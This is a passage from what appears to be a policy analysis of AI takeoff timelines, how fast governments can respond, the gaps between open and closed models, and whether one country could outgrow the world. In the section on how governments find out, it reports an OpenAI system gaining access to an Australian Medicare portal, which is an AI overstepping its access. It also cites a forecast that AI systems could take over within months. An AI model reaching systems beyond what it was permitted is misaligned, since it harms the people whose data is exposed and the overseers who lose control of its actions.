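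Under the Brookings plan, each government would commit a fixed share of its purchasing in certain areas for a fixed number of years, starting with critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics. The commitments would be reciprocal, so a Korean company could compete for a German contract and a German company for a Japanese one. With guaranteed orders, a company could borrow and build a product before it had many customers, much as Airbus did with its early aircraft. It would also collect data from real factories and power grids that could help it improve the product. Governments have already budgeted for much of this spending, so they would not need a new tax or new joint borrowing.

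The plan concentrates on AI for machines and industry because American companies are less dominant there. But China is already strong in this area. It accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and its companies would usually win on price. Brookings therefore recommends competing where customers care who controls the system, such as in power grids, where an operator may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

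Buying from a favoured group of suppliers is close to the protectionism that Leicht warns about in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Brookings tries to avoid this by keeping suppliers in several countries in competition, and by using American models or open-weight Chinese ones wherever buyers can adapt them cheaply and securely. The choice of sectors also helps, because a water company, for example, has no foreign competitors. If its AI costs 10 percent more, water bills rise slightly but exports do not suffer directly. However, water companies and hospitals are also prime targets for hackers, so using a second-rate defensive model could be a serious mistake.

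International trade rules limit how far governments can discriminate against foreign suppliers. Brookings thinks national security exceptions would leave enough room if governments rewarded security and performance instead of nationality. The US government may still object. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that recipients could not combine the Pax Silica declaration with "duplicative initiatives" at odds with American expectations. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent. Japan and South Korea, which Brookings wants at the centre of its coalition, have signed the declaration.

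Good organisation would matter as much as money. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project to build a shared cloud system. Airbus had a balance sheet, firm orders and responsibility for delivering a product. Gaia-X had members and standards but little capital, and no one in particular had to deliver a product. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

The proposal goes well beyond adoption to include shared computing and large training runs. Brookings estimates that it would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. It would also be slow. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028. Noetra, a Japanese company that Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans a general model around the 2028 fiscal year and one for robots around 2030. Governments could begin signing purchase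 commitments sooner, but in a rapid takeoff the products might be obsolete before delivery.

### What it assumes about a takeoff

The adoption view is well supported if no rapid takeoff happens. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI already helps improve AI but that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that AI research was nowhere close to improving itself without people. That claim is harder to defend now that AI agents do so much of the coding at AI companies, although Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the effect is still well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are mistaken, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". A government that relies entirely on their forecast should take that warning seriously.

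Even without a takeoff, access could become a problem. *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or perhaps three companies consolidating control of the best models, and those companies could then charge a Polish manufacturer high prices.

Even if a takeoff happens, the adoption view can still be right as long as good-enough models remain available. That depends mainly on how far open-weight models fall behind. Suppose the best American model saves a manufacturer $100 on each task and an open model saves $70. An American manufacturer that uses the best model for 20 of every 100 tasks saves $2,000, while a German one that uses the open model for 40 saves $2,800. In this case, wider adoption more than makes up for the weaker model.

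Now suppose the best model improves until it saves $300 a task, while the open one reaches only $100. The American company saves $6,000 and the German one $4,000. The German company would have to use AI for 60 tasks to match the American savings. If the American company moved up to 40 tasks, the German one could not catch up even by using AI for all 100. A company can't use AI for more than all of its work, so a lead in adoption is limited in a way that a lead in quality may not be.

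### When a rival's model sets the standard

In the German example, both companies gain. Supporters of the access view reply that the German company could still go bankrupt, because customers will buy from whichever company can charge less. As in cyber defence, a model is then good enough only if it is as good as the rival's, and a takeoff keeps raising that standard.

Winter-Levy and Leicht also question the historical comparison. They expect AI to be different from earlier technologies, which latecomers could adopt gradually while still catching up. A country that electrified twenty years late could install roughly the same motors as everyone else. In a takeoff, a company that spent two years reorganising around one model might then find its competitors using a far better one. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that those competitors also need time to reorganise, which is persuasive for a car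 plant but much less so for a software company.

Slow adoption can even make an attack more damaging. A criminal can use a new model without approval from a regulator or a data protection officer, while the hospital he attacks may need months to approve a defensive tool. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI does harm only when somebody deploys it, but one small group of criminals is enough to do that harm. This strengthens their case for resilience and weakens their case for worrying less about how fast capabilities improve.

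These objections matter much less for schools, tax offices and other services that do not compete with a rival. Stanford FSI therefore expects some countries to rely on good-enough AI for most purposes while seeking guaranteed access to the frontier for a few demanding ones. A government that wants to do this has to decide which uses belong in each group before it signs any contracts, and Stanford FSI finds that countries have often left this undecided.

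## Could governments respond in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have decades to adjust to AI, while some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027. A treaty, a shared frontier developer and a national adoption programme would each take years, so whether any plan described so far could be ready in time depends on which view is closer to the truth.

### How fast AI is improving

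The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR pays skilled programmers and engineers to do a task, records how long they take, and gives the same task to an AI agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "50 percent time horizon" as how long a person would need for a task that the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

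Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In more recent measurements, it doubled about every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Over two years, the horizon would grow to about 11 times its length at the slower rate and 64 times at the faster one.

Even specialists have trouble keeping up with AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was rough, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks that long. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were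 unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that progress was still rapid but harder to measure.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that error would shift the date of any given horizon by about five months, too little to matter much to a parliament. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for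 AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more serious limitation is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI running a research programme by itself would need this kind of judgement to decide what to work on.

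### What happens inside the AI companies

A takeoff would begin inside a frontier developer, and the best evidence from inside one is about Anthropic. A small METR team spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain.

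The doubling is also uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the answer.

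If the doubling is real, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Compute grew no faster than before, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that labour is now about ten times as productive. Anthropic's employees put the figure at 12 in informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

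None of this proves that progress has become self-sustaining. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution was well below the level needed for that. Cotra's calculation also gives reason for doubt, because AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. But METR's assessment covered models that Anthropic had not released, and the September estimate probably did not reflect them. AI's contribution may therefore be closer to the required level than that estimate suggested.

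OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. People remain central to the work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

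Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that AI is far less capable at real work than METR's chart suggests. He is right about this. If agents complete about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon on OpenAI's research is roughly three hours, whereas METR's readings had passed 16 hours by May. He also argues that progress on real work is much slower, because the tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time grew only slowly in length from June to October. However, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that success rate, which is below 80 percent, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. AI seems to be well behind METR's chart on real research but still improving quickly, at least where a low success rate is good enough.

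### What forecasters expect

METR's assessment changed some forecasts abruptly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in expectations. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the team, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The team published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

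Others who take a takeoff seriously disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

Forecasts made before November give much later dates. Negele and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found it plausible that AI would match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed experts in spring 2026. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the experts' median date for it was 2050, and the median among people with outstanding forecasting records was 2047.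 The dates differ partly because the forecasts define the milestone differently. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, while a company could automate its own research long before AI could do every lawyer's job.

The evidence for a takeoff in 2027 comes largely from one year at one company, and most of it is not public. It is too limited to make a takeoff next year the expected case, but it does make one a serious possibility. If governments wait for forecasters to agree, a takeoff could be over before they act.

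### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had hardly considered. The Act came into force in August 2024, 40 months after the proposal. Most of its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

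In 40 months, the task horizon becomes about 1,000 times as long if it doubles every four months, and about 50 times as long if it doubles every seven. If AI agents could do one-hour tasks when the Commission proposed a law, then at the faster rate they could do tasks that take a person about half a working year by the time the law came into force 40 months later. At the slower rate, they could do tasks that take a person a little over a week.

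If AI could complete tasks a thousand times longer, job losses and crime would not necessarily rise a thousandfold. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves colleagues and changing goals. METR (2026) therefore considers it risky to speculate about what a horizon of months or years would mean in practice. Companies also need time to put AI to work. But the effects can also arrive suddenly. If breaking into a hospital's network takes an expert 20 hours, an improvement in AI from 5-hour to 10-hour tasks may change little, while a further rise to 40 hours could put the attack within reach of many more criminals.

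Other responses take less time than the AI Act did, though several are still slow compared with AI:

| Response | Time needed | Doublings at four months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's gas terminals in 2022 | 10 months | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| A large data centre | At least 18 months | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| A frontier model from Leicht's shared developer | About 24 months | 6 | 3.4 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 months | 10 | 5.7 |
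| EU AI Act, from proposal to first postponed duties | 80 months | 20 | 11.4 |

These figures assume a steady doubling time, and in a takeoff it would shrink.

Expanding the electricity supply can take the longest. The International Energy Agency estimates that new grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that a rich country with enough power and chips to use AI widely in 2024 might not have enough in 2028. If it discovers the shortage during a takeoff, it cannot build enough new capacity in time.

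A determined government could probably act faster than the EU has with the AI Act. The postponement, for example, was a political choice to give companies more time. During the Covid pandemic, the British government introduced its emergency Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Regulators authorised the first vaccines before the end of the year. Even then, routine procedures may have caused some delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

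In March 2020, ministers could see on television that Italian hospitals were filling up, and they knew from earlier epidemics that keeping people apart would slow Covid-19. But the first months of an AI takeoff might look like just a series of better products, and ministers would have no measure that they knew would work.

### How long it takes to find out

An Australian case shows how late a government can learn about a problem on its own computers. In June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, ten to fourteen weeks after it happened. By the time of a hearing on 6 October, about four months had passed, long enough for the task horizon to double at the faster rate.

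A law requiring companies to report such incidents immediately would have saved Australia only ten days to six weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI discovered the incident. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew, and shortening that part would have required better monitoring by the company or by the agency that ran the portal.

Governments learn even later about progress inside the companies. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this disagreement sixteen weeks after the models existed. In the meantime Anthropic had finished training further models, according to The Indian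 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A ministry that follows only released products could miss the start of a takeoff. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The continuing acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policymakers find it hard to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the companies. He defended redacting details, saying they could help others go faster.

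### Why outside countries are slower still

American officials at least have jurisdiction over the companies and can summon their executives. Other governments mostly depend on what the companies publish or what the US government shares. Leicht argues that many middle powers also fail to act on information they already have, a problem he calls the "awareness gap".

Leicht's main example is the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on buying advanced AI chips. India's place in the second tier threatened its plans for large data centres, and the division of EU members between tiers threatened their joint projects. Leicht expected outrage and hard bargaining from presidents and prime ministers, but the matter stayed with fairly junior officials. The exception was the United Arab Emirates, which knew it had money and energy to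 offer and negotiated a chip deal that the framework would not have allowed. President Trump then scrapped the framework.

Leicht doubts that warnings from AI companies will close the gap. European officials have told him that visits from the companies' chief executives made them more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. He thinks security officials in allied governments would be more believable, and he considers Britain unusually well informed. He also doubts that a single shock will alert governments, since a country can fall behind a little each month without a crisis. Seven governments have since launched EFAI, which weakens this part of his argument, though a laboratory due to start work in 2027 is a modest response.

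Governments can expect rapid AI progress and still be unprepared for it. In 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Negele and colleagues judged Europe unprepared. They found that its governments had little capacity to follow frontier AI and that its strategies did not fit together or match the speed of the competition. They finished their research in November 2025, before the EU chose sites for new data centres or launched its laboratory, but neither project helps a government understand what is happening inside an American company.

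Testing a model also takes skilled people, and few countries have them. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on its tasks, even with an established team and equipment, and it has skipped some important releases for lack of capacity. Britain can do some of this work itself, and France or Japan could hire people to do it. The Netherlands and South Korea might have to decide within weeks whether to use their position in the chip industry, but their chip engineers are not necessarily experts on AI models. A government like Bangladesh's would probably learn about a dangerous model from the news or from an attack.

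### What could make governments faster

An AI security institute, a public body that tests advanced models, can help a government find out sooner. Britain founded one in 2023, and it has tested American models before their release. But the institute depends on the companies' cooperation, and early access to a finished model gives it little information about how fast the next one is coming. METR learned about Anthropic's acceleration from internal records and interviews, so an institute that wanted the same warning would need similar access.

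That access may be getting easier to obtain. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up their research. Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, from early December, reports that OpenAI is also allowing some form of "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed five elements for AI legislation. These measures mainly concern American oversight. An Australian or Brazilian minister would still need someone to pass the findings on, and confidentiality rules could prevent that. Middle powers would do better to ask for seats on the evaluation teams than for a copy of the public report. The EU could make such seats a condition of selling in its market, while smaller countries would have to rely on results shared by a larger partner's institute.

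Better information helps only if a government can act on it quickly. One way to act quickly is to agree in advance how to respond to a particular finding. Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold of this kind. The company meets it when AI makes its overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

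The disagreement shows how hard such a rule is to write. METR estimates that progress has sped up 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, almost exactly the threshold, but only 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, far below it. Governments that had tied an emergency to this number would now be arguing about statistics. They could instead take cheap measures on weak evidence and keep disruptive ones for strong evidence. At 1.4, for instance, a government might back up health records, call in technical staff and reserve computing capacity abroad. It might activate emergency powers only if two independent teams had confirmed a doubling. A false alarm at the lower level would then waste some money but would not close businesses or suspend laws.

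Emergency powers remove much of the remaining delay, but they apply only within a country's borders. A Canadian government could order its hospitals to disconnect vulnerable systems, direct domestic data centres to essential services, or suspend procurement rules so that its cyber agency could buy a defensive model the same day, but it could not order a company in San Francisco to stop training. These powers therefore help a government respond to an attack or a sudden loss of service, but give it almost no control over the takeoff itself.

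Acting quickly also carries risks. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. A government that gives itself emergency powers over AI could also misuse them or refuse to give them up, so the law should make them expire every few weeks unless parliament renews them.

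AI could speed up some government work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends acting before a crisis to remove the bureaucratic obstacles to official use of advanced AI. With approved tools, a ministry could analyse a new model's effects or draft a regulation in hours. Ministers would still need to agree, and courts would still need to hear objections. The ministry would also be relying on a foreign model when access was most in doubt. The US government's brief cut-off of access in June 2026 is a good reason to keep an older model running on domestic machines for this work.

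Negele and colleagues recommend that von der Leyen first commission a preparedness report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would examine how Europe could benefit from AI without losing its independence and how its institutions could cope with rapid change. It would also get the attention of heads of government, whose involvement Leicht considers essential. But Draghi's report took about a year, long enough for three doublings at the faster rate, and the EU would still have to act on the new report's advice. *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls for quicker policy procedures, better forecasting and technical experts throughout government, whom governments can begin hiring before the report is finished.

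Poorer countries cannot afford most of this, but some useful preparations cost little. A health ministry can keep paper procedures ready, and neighbouring countries can share one team that receives warnings from Britain or the EU. A government can also decide now which official may disconnect a public network at night without waiting for the cabinet.

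## Would the leader's advantage grow or shrink?

Governments that react late to a takeoff could still recover if the leading country's advantage faded, as Britain's industrial lead did. Supporters of the prevention view expect the advantage to keep growing once AI does most AI research. An economic argument supports this expectation, but so far the best models anyone can download have stayed only months behind the best closed ones.

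### How one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He calls his answers tentative. Ordinary growth would not be enough. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century.

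Davidson expects large economies to increase their lead over small ones once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country today can't quickly turn its output into more workers. With advanced AI, it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend, so growth would speed up as an economy got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, and his argument fails if they are right.

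In an invented example, an economy with output Y grows by 0.001 × Y² a year. The leader starts with an output of 60 and the follower with 40.

| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 10 years | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| After 15 years | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The leader grows at 6 percent a year at the start and the follower at 4 percent. By year 15, the rates are 60 and 10 percent. The follower is then two and a half times as rich as it was at the start, but its share of total output has fallen from 40 to 14 percent. After sixteen and a half years, the leader has 98 percent. The formula gives the leader infinite output soon after that, so it can describe only a limited period. A real leader would dominate only if its growth became very fast before it hit physical limits. Davidson thinks this is plausible because he can imagine factories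 and AI systems eventually doubling in weeks.

### What could hold the leader back

Trade spreads growth between countries. If the two economies in the example traded so freely that their combined output set the growth rate of both, each would start out growing at 10 percent a year, and the leader's share would stay at 60 percent. The United States has only about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

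A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. Davidson thinks AI could push the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise, starting from a quarter, would take the United States to about 70 percent. The comparison is weak because Britain started from a tiny share and had far more room to grow.

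The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could outgrow everyone else. Davidson envisions a bloc that excludes authoritarian countries. Japan and Germany would probably belong to it. Indonesia, which is neither an American ally nor an authoritarian rival, could end up inside or outside it.

Even a very large country would suffer if it stopped trading, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy then doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months. He thinks the leader would more likely reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to get a deal that let it pull ahead.

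His most serious objection is that technology spreads to other countries. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the past century because they could adopt methods others had already worked out. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American techniques. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works, and people with access to a model can train another one on its answers.

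American companies would also want to share the technology, because most of the factories and workers that make AI valuable are abroad. An American AI might direct German workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would build the next generation in Germany. A country with few factories would gain much less. To stop the technology from spreading, the US government would have to forbid its companies' most profitable sales, and Chinese rivals could take that business.

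Members of a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also have reason to worry that some of them could later be left behind in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country, since its government could keep half the economy from splitting off.

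He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with "a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group doing this after a coup, with obedient AI running the government and the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend today's controls on chip exports.

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Technology has limits, so followers would eventually catch up with a leader that stayed on Earth. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so far more is available in space. A country with 90 percent of world output could use its lead to take 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and then it would stay ahead even when everyone had the same technology. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, 60 percent of world output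 might be enough. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but nobody could enforce it against a country so far ahead.

Davidson also considers whether a company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and more than half of the world's physical capital, such as buildings and machines, which he values at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, his earlier estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would have only $1.7 trillion. He now finds faster doubling more plausible, but still thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world.

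### Whether a head start is enough

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that a head start in AI could be enough without any special effort to stop leaks, because spies and engineers work at human speed. Suppose AI makes technology advance 100 times as fast as it does now, and a foreign company takes six months to work out how a new American product was made. By then, the product would be out of date by what is now fifty years of progress. Once AI did all the research, fewer people would also be in a position to leak anything. Kokotajlo thinks that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

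Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. A German company could copy American products much faster with rented American AI, or with a Chinese model a few months old. He accepted that during a very fast software takeoff, a model six months behind might be too weak for this. But soon after the burst of software progress ended, followers would have AI almost as good as the leader's. Followers could still catch up if robot factories took years to spread.

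Kokotajlo expects the factories to spread so fast that the leader would already produce more than half of world output by then. He and Davidson disagree mainly about how quickly robots and factories could reproduce themselves, and no existing factory comes close enough to doing so to settle the question. Davidson's answer is convincing if factories take years to build and followers can use good AI in the meantime. It is much weaker for a country that has lost access to American models and has only older ones.

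### How far behind open models are

A German company that lost access to its American AI could still download an open-weight model, so how far these models lag behind closed ones is a good measure of how far behind the company would be. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better.

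This method favors the open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times with resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. The 8-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index also looks like more than four months of progress, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

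Open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The best open model that AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as an Anthropic model from February, but in simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched one from November 2025.

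The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of skills. In April, it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer model was roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Open models appear closer to closed models on public tests than on private ones, perhaps because their developers prepare more for the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten when they are private. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On a public science test, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored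 80.

The science test exaggerates the contrast, because strong models are already near its maximum score. The lag measured on private tests may also be slightly too large, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and this can make the models perform worse.

The most recent figures, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly in September and six to seven months for hacking in October.

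| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 17 public and private tests | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
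| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four, and the lag has also grown since January 2025 in the analysis of 17 tests. AISI found that the lag had shrunk for hacking, though Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. The methods differ too much to combine these estimates into a single trend. Half a year, give or take several months, is a reasonable summary of the lag.

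The lag also varies a lot between tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the leading American models at programming the visible parts of websites. A week later, British and American officials reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 was well behind at cyberattacks. They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

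### Why the same lag matters more in a takeoff

When AI improves faster, a follower that stays four months behind falls further behind in capability. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as a follower L months behind. The table shows this factor for three lags from the measured range.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
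|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

Suppose the follower is four months behind the leader, and its AI can do tasks that take a person four hours. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, the leader's AI can do six-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, the leader's AI can do eight-hour tasks. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI can do 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days of work.

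To stay within a factor of two at that speed, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month. This would be very hard for a developer that trains its own models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an example of how long a training run might take. With a run of that length, even a follower that learned all the leader's methods on the day of a release would be behind by a factor of eight when its own run finished. AI might speed up training, but the leader would benefit from that too.

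The value of a factor of 16 depends on the frontier premium. An older model is sometimes good enough, including for criminals. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, another open model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What could widen the gap

Developers of open models have far less compute than the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Open-model developers could compensate by inventing better methods, but testing those methods also takes compute. Developers with plenty of compute made most of the important advances in language models, and they can afford to hire the best researchers.

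Smaller developers can also copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders also copy from the followers, especially from companies that publish their models. And even though they can copy, the followers still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

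Distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers most. DeepSeek's R1 solved 80 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics test. After training on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 73 percent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 29 percent.

Epoch estimates that distillation can make a developer's compute several times more effective. If it let a follower use only a third as much compute to match a model, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to about threefold. But much of a model's reasoning ability comes from trial and error, which the follower would still have to spend compute on.

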